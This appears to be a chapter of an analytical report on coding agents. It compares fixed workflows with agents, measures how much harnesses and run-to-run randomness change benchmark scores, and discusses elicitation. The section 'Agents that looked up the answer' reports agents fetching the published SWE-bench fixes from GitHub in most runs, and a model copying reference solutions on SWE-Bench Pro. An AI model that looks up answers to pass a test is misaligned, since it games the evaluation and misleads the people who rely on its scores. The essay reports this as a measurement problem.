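Many developers now think that models do much of the planning that harnesses used to impose. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* describes how this happened in Claude Code. At launch, the model needed a to-do list to stay on track, and it still forgot its tasks, so the harness reminded it every five turns. The reminders hindered later models, which would stick to the list when they should have changed it. Anthropic replaced the list with a different task tool, partly because subagents could not easily share the list.

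The experiments fit this account but do not prove it. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the competition problems and GPT-5, a reasoning model, solved 205, both without a planning harness. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause. In Fan and colleagues' study, planning stopped improving accuracy as models got stronger. But stronger models differ from weaker ones in many ways besides reasoning. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare the same model with reasoning on and off, and with a planning stage on and off, using the same tools throughout. If planning has moved into the model, the planning stage should help much more when reasoning is off.

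The model cannot take over everything a planning stage does. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, treats planning as a way for the harness to control the order of work, as well as a form of reasoning. A plan saved in a file also survives when the harness shortens the history, while the model's own reasoning may be lost. In March 2026, Anthropic used a separate planner alongside a generator and an evaluator for coding jobs that ran across several sessions, dividing the work into manageable parts and passing written documents from one session to the next.

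## Could a fixed workflow do the same work?

A harness that makes the model plan first still lets the model choose the steps. A programmer could instead write the steps once and call the model only for the steps that need it. People who see agents as old automation under a new name think this would be enough for most of what agents do.

### The repackaging argument

Software has been able to take several actions without supervision for decades. Since the 1970s, Unix users have chained programs with "pipes", which feed one program's output into the next. Robotic process automation (RPA), which many large companies adopted in the 2010s, operates the screens of existing software much as a clerk would, for instance to copy figures from an email into an accounts program. Zapier, founded in 2011, lets people who can't program link online services. A shop can use it to add a row to a spreadsheet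 and email the warehouse whenever an order arrives. All of these systems can branch or retry when something fails.

The second premise is that adding a language model to one step does not change the order of the steps, as in the surfing website's translation pipeline.

Third, many products sold as agents are fixed workflows. *Workflow vs. Agent*, an essay on Hugging Face's website, describes systems in which several models play different roles, vote and retry failed steps. Such a system is still a workflow if the programmer fixed every branch and stopping rule, even though it looks like a team of agents. On this argument, these products differ from earlier workflows only in having a new name and a better component for reading and writing text.

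Some evidence supports the third premise. Gartner (2025), a research and consulting company, accuses many vendors of "agent washing", which means rebranding chatbots, AI assistants and robotic process automation as agents. It estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors are "real". Its announcement doesn't explain how it counted them or what qualifies a vendor, so outsiders can't check the number. Gartner (2026) was still warning about agent washing in May, this time in supply chain planning software.

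*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it draws on interviews with 20 teams that build these systems and a survey of the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams said they had deliberately given up some capability to keep the systems reliable and under control.

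The sample came partly from the researchers' own professional networks, and the study ended in November 2025, so these shares may not hold for the whole industry today. Some of the 16 systems also combined fixed steps with decisions made by an agent. One prepares requests for insurance approval by checking coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order, but an agent works out how to do each part.

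I therefore think the third premise is right about much of the market, but the conclusion does not follow from it.

Companies sell workflows as agents, which reflects how products are labeled and what customers trust. This doesn't settle whether a workflow could do what a real agent does. Gartner doesn't conclude that a workflow could, and in its 2025 announcement it calls agentic AI "a leap forward" beyond scripted bots.

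### What the programmer has to foresee

A workflow can follow only the branches that someone wrote. A job with ten steps and three options at each step has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes.

The programmer's job can be easier than the number of routes suggests. If the right option at each step depends only on what that step finds, ten three-way rules cover every route. If it depends on everything that happened before, the programmer may need a separate rule for each of 29,524 situations (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹). In both cases someone has to know the options beforehand, which is often the main difficulty.

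Entering invoices into an accounts system is a job where the options are known. A fixed pipeline could work like this:

1. Convert the file to text.
2. Have a model copy out the supplier, invoice number, date, net amount, tax and total.
3. Check in ordinary code that the supplier is on the company's list, that the invoice number is new, and that the net amount plus tax equals the total.
4. File the invoice if it passes, and send it to a person if it doesn't.

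Varied invoice layouts used to be a problem for automation, but the model handles them in step 2. If it misreads a total of £240 as £420, the check in step 3 catches the mistake. An agent with the same tools would at best choose the same four steps, but it would need extra model calls to do so and might sometimes skip the check.

Suppose customers in New Zealand complain that their invoices are dated a day early. An agent might start with the code that prints the date and find nothing wrong. It then checks the database, where the date is already wrong, and the program that writes to the database. That program hasn't changed for a year, but someone recently upgraded a library it uses, and the new version defaults to London time. Changing one line in a settings file fixes the problem.

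Each discovery determined where the agent looked next. A programmer could have written a workflow that checks the library's time zone, but only after finding out that the time zone was the problem. However, a programmer could write a more general workflow for bugs that finds a likely location, proposes a fix and tests it.

### Agentless against SWE-agent

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built such a workflow to find out whether repairing software requires an agent. The program, mentioned earlier among the coding harnesses, worked in three phases in their experiments:

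1. *Locate.* The model reads the bug report and a list of the project's files, and names the suspicious ones. A similarity search suggests others. For the top three files, the model sees an outline of the code, picks out the relevant parts, reads them and names the places to edit. It does this last step four times.
2. *Repair.* For each of the four sets of places, the model writes ten candidate fixes, which makes 40 in all.
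3. *Validate.* The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program uses one of these and the project's existing tests to filter the candidates, then submits the fix that occurs most often among those left.

Agentless, a fixed workflow, solved 38.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4o. SWE-agent, which lets the model choose each action, solved 23.2% with the same model. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, Agentless solved 32.0% at an average cost of $0.70, and SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53. OpenAI used Agentless to present the coding scores of GPT-4o and o1.

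Agentless could choose among 40 fixes, but this explains only part of the gap. With four candidates per task, it still solved 80 of the 300 Lite tasks, compared with SWE-agent's 55. The benchmark also suited a pipeline, since about half of the bug reports indicated which file to edit. On reports that gave no clue to the location, several commercial agents did better than Agentless. Most of their makers had not disclosed which models they used, so the agents' freedom to search may not fully explain their lead.

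Agentless also can't return to an earlier stage to correct a mistake. In 18% of the Lite tasks, its first stage missed the file that the project's developers had edited. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that when every candidate fix fails validation, Agentless can't revise the location or the fixes.

Later models removed most of SWE-agent's disadvantage. The table compares fixed pipelines with agents on SWE-bench Verified. The Claude figures come from Guo and colleagues, and the Kimi-Dev figures from *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

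| Model | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Agentless: 38.8% | SWE-agent: 23.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless: 50.8% | SWE-agent with added tools: 49.0%; OpenHands: 53.0% |
| Kimi-Dev, one attempt | 48.0% | 48.6% |
| Kimi-Dev, 40 fixes and 40 tests | 60.4% | Not reported |

The differences for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are too small to mean much, because reported scores vary even for the same program and model. For AutoCodeRover, another repair program, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists 46.2% and Guo and colleagues list 51.8%. Guo and colleagues' highest score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 53.6%, for PatchPilot, a structured workflow with an added stage for refining fixes.

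Kimi-Dev allows a closer comparison. Yang and colleagues trained this open model on the separate stages of an Agentless-style pipeline, then on about 5,000 agent trajectories so that it could also work as an agent. With one attempt each, the two versions did almost equally well. The pipeline led by about 12 points when it generated many fixes and tests and chose among them, which a developer could also do with several runs of an agent.

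Agents now have the highest scores. Mini-SWE-agent solved 82.6% of the tasks with GPT-5.5 and 97.0% with Claude Opus 5. But these are much newer models, and Guo and colleagues list no Agentless result for any model after DeepSeek V3, so a current model might also do very well in a fixed pipeline. The evidence supports only the conclusion that letting the model choose its actions was a handicap on this benchmark in 2024 and no longer was by 2025.

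### Retrying instead of deliberating

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made a similar challenge to more elaborate agents. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, in a version that supplies example tests for each. Three published systems, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, had the model debug its code, explore alternative solutions or reflect on its failures. The researchers compared them with three simple rules:

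- **Retry:** run the model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests.
- **Warming:** do the same, but make the model's choice of words a little more random each time.
- **Escalation:** start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much.

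The simple rules also use a loop and feedback from tests, but code determines what happens after a failure. On these problems, checking and retrying seem to account for the agents' success, and the extra deliberation added no measurable benefit. But deliberation has little opportunity to help on HumanEval, because each problem requires only a single function and there is no large project to explore. Kapoor and colleagues say that such techniques might still help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

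Cost still complicates comparisons between agents. In 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported on two agents that differed ninefold in cost but by only two percentage points in accuracy.

### The same tools in a fixed or free order

The most direct test of workflows against agents is in a more recent paper, *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, by Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026). They built a workflow by hand for each of 19 kinds of task, including medical calculations, tax rules and trip planning. They then gave the same tools to a ReAct agent, which chose for itself what order to use them in. The workflows and the agent both used DeepSeek-V3.1.

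| System | Average score | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 0.64 | $0.70 |
| ReAct agent | 0.56 | $1.66 |
| One model call, no tools | 0.47 | $0.44 |

The test did not hold cost equal, but the workflows were both cheaper and more accurate on average, so equal budgets would hardly have put the agent ahead. The workflows won on 12 of the 19 tasks. Their biggest leads were on questions about financial reports (0.75 against 0.32) and on tax rules (0.50 against 0.15). The agent did better on seven, including simulated customer service for a shop, where it scored 0.56 against 0.52. That task is among the more open-ended, because the customer's replies affect what has to happen next.

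The workflows had more human help. The researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning the systems, while the agent had a default prompt, and its tool calls often failed because it wrote them incorrectly. When the researchers improved the prompt for a single model call, its average rose to 0.56, the same as the agent's. A stronger model or a better prompt might also have closed much of the gap between the agent and the workflows. Still, one would expect this result if a workflow contains useful knowledge about a task that the agent has to work out again on every run.

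Kumar and colleagues also had a model write the workflows. In one version, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly examined failures and rewrote the program. On eight of the tasks, the best such method averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the handwritten workflows, though the 0.76 is somewhat inflated because the researchers reported each program's best round. For trip planning, the score rose from 0.21 to 1.00. The final program made no model calls, so ordinary code could do the whole task once a model had worked out how to write it.

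### When each one wins

A workflow is usually cheaper per run than an agent, but someone has to build it. If it costs *F* more to build and maintain than an agent, and each run costs *w* with the workflow and *a* with the agent, the workflow is cheaper overall after *F*/(*a* − *w*) runs.

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared robotic process automation (RPA) with an agent on reports from a healthcare portal. They were equally reliable, but RPA cost $0.030 per report and the agent cost $0.187. If the RPA script cost an extra $5,000 to build and maintain, it would pay for itself after about 32,000 reports. A clinic that handles a few hundred a year would spend less with the agent. The experiment used a stable website and did not fully test what happens when the layout changes, which is when a script is likely to need repair.

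Agents can also reduce the cost of building workflows. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) describes software that turns records of an agent's runs into a fixed workflow. On 30 new instances of the same tasks, the median workflow run was 98 times cheaper than the median agent run, and ten of the workflow runs cost nothing. At the reported average costs, a workflow that cost 50 cents to produce would pay for itself after about 190 runs.

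**Predictability.** With a workflow, the developer knows in advance which actions are possible and roughly what they will cost. This matters most when a mistake would be serious and nobody can check the result quickly. For the insurance requests in Pan and colleagues' study, for example, the only feedback may be a financial loss or a delay for a patient. But a fixed order of steps doesn't make the model's answers correct. The invoice pipeline would still file an invoice with the wrong date, because none of its checks covers the date.

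Developers can gain some of the same safety by adding a verifier to an agent. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026), an agent using GPT-5 mini had up to 30 steps to repair a faulty network. Feedback from a verifier cut the rate at which repairs broke something else from 4.4% to 1.3% and roughly halved the cost, but the agent's repair score fell slightly, from 45.2% to 40.8%.

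Agents have an advantage over fixed workflows when the system has to find out what a task involves. The network agent could look up configuration files and the network's layout as it worked. With verifier feedback and only 20 steps, it scored 42.7%, beating a single model call by 10%, at a cost of about five cents per task.

*When Do Agents Help?* (2026) found a similar pattern in matching classical texts to their translations. The agent cost about 1.8 times as much as a direct model call. It made fewer errors on passages prepared in advance, and it recovered much more of the text from whole published documents, where it also had to find the matching material.

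Developers can combine fixed workflows and agents in the same job. An invoice workflow could hand only the rejected invoices to an agent, which might search old emails to find out why a total is wrong. An agent that handles customer complaints could call a fixed refund procedure as a tool, so that the model decides whether to start a refund but can't skip the procedure's checks.

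## How much does the software around the model matter?

A developer who uses an agent also has to choose a harness, the software around the model, and companies advertise that theirs gives better results. If they are right, some of the apparent progress in models is progress in ordinary software. The obvious test is to run the same model in two harnesses on the same tasks and compare the scores.

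This test needs repeated runs of the same model in the same harness, a control that most published comparisons leave out. Models generate text partly at random, so each run will solve somewhat different tasks. Without knowing how much the score varies between these runs, no one can tell whether a three-point gain came from a change in the harness.

### Running the same agent twice

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested three open models with two harnesses and two randomness settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the model to always choose the most likely next token did not remove the variation, because details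 such as how a server groups requests slightly change the model's calculations.

Small differences can grow over a long run. In one example, two runs of the same model began a task with 93 identical tokens of reasoning. One then wrote that it would search for a certain piece of code, while the other wrote that it would check the source code. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

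Results on individual tasks vary much more from run to run than the averages do. One model solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a model that scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. An agent that makes a mistake early may have too few steps left to recover.

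Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true improvement of two points would typically take about nine runs of each agent, but most papers report only one.

### Seven models in three harnesses

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the differences between harnesses with the variation between repeat runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated the runs for five models in all three harnesses and for the other two in at least one. They excluded eight SWE-bench Verified tasks that need a public website. The remaining tasks formed a hard set of 45, which reviewers had estimated would take a person more than an hour each, and a large set of 447, which four of the models attempted.

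The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each combination solved. Where there are several numbers, they are repeated runs of the same setup. (Technical faults removed one or two tasks from two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs.)

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 | 19, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
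| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

The best harness changes from model to model, and averaged over the seven models, the harnesses differ by at most 1.5 points. In the first run, HY4-Preview solved five more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, which would have looked like a clear win without a rerun. In the second run, it solved 24 tasks in every harness.

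Liu and Han also counted "flips", tasks that one run solves and another doesn't. On the hard set, two runs of the same setup differed on a median of 13% of tasks. Two runs of the same model in different harnesses also differed on 13%, and runs of two different models in the same harness differed on 26%.

These rates give a rough idea of how large a gap chance can produce. Suppose two identical runs disagree on a share *f* of *N* tasks, and each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of

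√(*f*/*N*)

With *f* = 0.13 and *N* = 45, this is about 5.4 points, so a five-point gap on the hard set means very little. On the large set, one model's results differed between runs on about 7% of tasks. With *N* = 445, the number of tasks that could be scored, that gives about 1.3 points.

The large set therefore allows firmer conclusions. Four models and three pairs of harnesses give twelve comparisons, and in eight of them the data rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction, at 90% confidence. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a margin of about one point, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much fixed text with every request.

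Even on the large set, a single run could be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which is statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han then removed parts of Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks in each of three runs with Claude Code unmodified. It solved 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, 34 without the shell, and 34 with a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. The old version cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it did not turn on extended reasoning by default.

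The pattern was similar on 400 spreadsheet tasks, where no two harnesses differed by more than two points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. These tests used only one model, so the evidence outside programming is thinner.

### The exceptions

Two differences were too large to dismiss as chance, and both involved OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70.1% of the large set, 8 to 9 percentage points less than the other two harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard set over two runs, but by less than two points on the large set. A company that tested OpenCode with only one of these models would have misjudged how it performs with the other.

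The Qwen result is probably due to how the two harnesses handle replies that are cut off. A harness limits the length of each reply, and Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached the limit while it was still reasoning. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed.

However, the fixes this explanation suggests helped less than expected. On the affected tasks, raising OpenCode's limit increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. In a separate test, adding Claude Code's prompt to continue raised the average from 58.5% to 63.4%. Both gains could be chance. Whether a reply gets cut off varies from run to run, so many of the affected tasks might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

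### Differences in cost

The choice of harness affected cost more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, an attempt cost 3 to 4 times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

An agent resends its history at every step, so its token use depends on the length of the fixed text in each request, how quickly the history grows, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a smaller harness doesn't always use fewer tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, where it took an average of 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

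*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was borderline statistically significant. Token use differed much more, with the OpenCode harness using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness.

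The factor of 40 is hard to believe. Goose's reported total with one of the models works out to about 750 tokens per turn. Even mini-SWE-agent's fixed instructions are longer than that, and a harness must resend its instructions with each request. Goose probably left repeated text out of its count, while the totals for the other two harnesses included it. Vats and Golev acknowledge that accounting differences may explain part of the gap. Liu and Han's factor of 3 to 4 is more reliable because they priced each kind of token separately, using a single price list.

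### Agents that looked up the answer

Liu and Han discarded their first results because the agents had access to the web, where the real fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public. In 312 of 439 runs (71%) with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the scored runs that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models looked up the fix in 4 of 445 runs. Liu and Han then blocked all network access except to the model and repeated the experiment.

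*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a different set of coding tasks. One leading model solved 351 tasks by copying the reference solution word for word from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

This matters when comparing harnesses because their web tools differ. A harness with good web search could gain many points on a public benchmark just by making the answers easier to find, but that wouldn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed before.

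### Do other comparisons agree?

Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, with network access blocked. Engineers had already repaired or removed hundreds of faulty tasks. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

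The harness hardly mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Inkling was an exception, doing 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in Pi.

The study also breaks down the variance in results across attempts. The task explains 32% of it, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the remaining 65% is a mixture of chance and particular agents suiting particular tasks. The study cannot separate these two because each combination of model and harness attempted each task only once.

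The 0.3% figure understates the harness's importance. Averaged over the three models, the harnesses have success rates of 94.3%, 92.2% and 95.2%, so the best leads the worst by three points. If each attempt counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall success rate. Here that is about 0.057. The variance of the three harness averages is about 0.00016, or 0.3% of the total. A three-point gap can matter to someone choosing a product, but it is very small compared with the gap between easy and hard tasks.

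Similarly, the model's share is small because all three models solved most of the tasks. Adding GPT-4 would have raised the share a great deal, so the study doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant.

Its other results are relevant to Raschka's guess that an open model in a good harness could match commercial coding agents. Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent solved 97.5% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% in Claude Code. Opus 5 had a clearer lead on the 51 hardest tasks, solving 98.0% compared with 90.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.2% for Kimi K3.

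*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of work, using professional projects from 55 fields, many of which involve desktop software. With GPT-5.5 as the model, scores ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses, a spread of 4.9 points. With Claude Opus 4.7, the spread across three harnesses was 7.2 points. Across fourteen models in a single harness, it was 16.8 points.

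This supports the view that the model matters more, but the comparison is loose. Fourteen results will usually cover a wider range than five, some of the models were weak, and most results in the harness comparisons come from single runs. Those ranges also leave out a large gap between two harnesses. GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, but only 7.2% in Codex.

A simple harness did well here too. The researchers cut OpenClaw down to a loop, a set of tools and a way to shorten the history. With GPT-5.5, their version scored 23.0%, close to Codex's 24.0%, at a little over half the cost.

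In February 2026 METR compared commercial coding agents with its own harnesses because people suspected that its measurements understated what the models could do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It usually runs models in either a plain ReAct loop or Triframe, a harness in which one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and several others rate the proposals.

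Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in the plain loop as in Claude Code. When METR repeatedly resampled its results at random and recalculated the time horizons, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples, which somewhat favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

METR may have underestimated the commercial products. Its versions of them had some minor flaws, and the products were designed for people who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR also worried that Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling the limit barely changed the result.

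### Where the harness made a large difference

The strongest evidence that this software matters comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team had tested every model in a standard harness called CORE-Agent, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%. The team's later report, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, says the same model scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, ran it in Claude Code.

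| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

A gap of 36 points is far too large to be random variation between runs. It also reversed the ranking of two models. Opus 4.5 looked worse than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, so someone who compared them only in that harness would have concluded that Anthropic's models were getting worse.

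The team also corrected some grading mistakes, which raised the score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. Most of the mistakes were correct answers marked wrong because they were rounded differently or reached by another method.

METR tested the same model and product, so its result helps interpret the CORE-Bench gap. If a plain loop can match Claude Code on METR's tasks, the 36 points probably come more from CORE-Agent holding the model back than from anything special in Claude Code. The team similarly suggests that detailed instructions that had helped weaker models hindered a stronger one. It also suggests that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

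Scores on *ARC-AGI-3* also differ widely between setups. The benchmark puts an agent in small interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% in the standard setup. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% and 62.7%, respectively.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the two setups differ. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets long. Running GPT-6 Astra this way was also cheaper, at $19,000 instead of $26,000, perhaps because the model did not have to repeat earlier reasoning.

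OpenAI had drawn attention to these two features that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the two features on.

The harness features that ARC Prize describes only help a model remember what it has already worked out, and don't tell it how to play. The model found the rules itself, and it could use them much better when the harness let it keep its reasoning. Still, the sceptical complaint in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is fair in that a score of 99.9% needs the setup stated next to it.

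Other studies found sizeable gaps between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites differences on SWE-bench Verified of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. The GAIA study described earlier found gaps of 6 to 28 points on harder questions, though its harnesses had different tools.

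*OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models in five harnesses on business tasks, with two sets of tools. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4. Part of this gap is due to chance, because it compares the highest and lowest of five results. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical on SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst of five identical runs would differ by about 3.5 points on average, leaving more than half of the median gap unexplained.

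### When is the harness important?

The two groups of results are compatible, because most of the small differences come from comparing mature harnesses on the kinds of tasks they were built for. Every harness in Liu and Han's experiment let the model run commands, read the output and edit files. Once a model can do these things, further engineering of the harness seems to help it fix few additional bugs. The large differences mostly arise when a harness hinders the model or discards something it needs.

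What the harness keeps in the context window matters more when the window is small. Liu and Han cite Lewis (2026), who found that better management of the history nearly doubled a small model's score when its window held only 20,000 tokens. Liu and Han saw a weaker effect with a window of 131,000 tokens. Mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens the history, overflowed the window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. With the other harnesses, the model solved only three of those 11, so most were probably too hard for it anyway.

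A model can score much lower in a harness that suits it poorly. Devstral-2, an open coding model, averaged 63.5% over ten runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' own minimal harness, but 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. A faulty connection between the harness and the benchmark can lower the score even more. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. When a harness scores this low, a technical fault is the first thing to suspect.

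In a software project, an agent can recover much of what it forgets by rereading files or rerunning tests, and its earlier edits are saved on disk. In an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, the rules the agent has worked out exist only in its history. This probably explains why preserving the model's reasoning mattered so much in those games.

A model that reasons less may also need more from its harness. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode, possibly because these fuller harnesses made up for the missing reasoning. However, HY4-Preview lost 11 points in Claude Code when they switched off its reasoning, and both results are uncertain because there were only 45 tasks.

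Training can make a model dependent on one harness. Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on records from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another, while models without this training varied far less. In such cases, it makes little sense to divide credit for the score between the model and the harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark.

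Comparisons between models are most reliable when the gap is much larger than these effects or appears in several harnesses. The rise described earlier, from 52.8% to 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent between two Claude models released nine months apart, is large enough, and similar gains appeared in other harnesses. A lead of two or three points from single runs in different harnesses is weak evidence that one model is better.

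## Do tools and loops create ability or bring out ability already there?

A different harness can raise a model's score by dozens of points without changing the model. One explanation, called the elicitation view, is that the model already had the ability from training and the weaker harness prevented it from showing. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools and similar means, without retraining it.

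The rival view is that the ability belongs to the whole system. Removing an appendix takes both a surgeon and equipment such as a scalpel, lights and anaesthetic, so it would be odd to say that the equipment merely reveals an ability the surgeon had without it.

The difference matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities. If the elicitation view is right, a low score may only mean that the testers used a poor harness. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend testing with the best tools and agent software available. They would treat even that result as a lower bound, since someone may build better ones later. If the ability belongs to the system, testers also have to ask which tools and information a user could connect to the model.

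### A fix that depends on an error message

Suppose a program crashes because a new version of a library renamed one of its settings. The new name isn't in the bug report or the model's training data, so when asked for a fix, the model suggests a few plausible names, all wrong. Working as an agent, the same model runs the program and gets the message "unknown setting 'encoding', did you mean 'charset'?" It then changes that one word, and the program works.

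The model already knew how to use the message. It would have done just as well if a person had pasted the message into a chat, and a much weaker model in the same harness might have read the message and still failed. But the new name was not in the model, and no prompt could have brought it out. The theorem on tools described earlier covers this situation, in which the model could fix the bug given the message and the system could fix it given only the report.

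Other error messages give the model no new information. If it has misspelt a variable, the message points to a mistake it could have found by rereading its code. The elicitation view fits this case much better, because asking the model to check its work might have had the same effect. One way to tell the cases apart is to let the model try many times without the message.

### Many guesses or one search

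In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment with searches instead of error messages. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attempted each of 100 questions 64 times. Each question required two linked facts, such as the nationality of the director of a certain film. The model's search tool covered ten paragraphs per question, two of which held the necessary facts.

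| Searches allowed per attempt | Average success per attempt | Questions solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 3 |
| 1 | 30.7% | 67 |
| 2 | 34.1% | 76 |
| 5 | 36.3% | 77 |

One attempt with one search succeeded far more often than 64 attempts with none, so repeated guessing was no substitute for reading a result.

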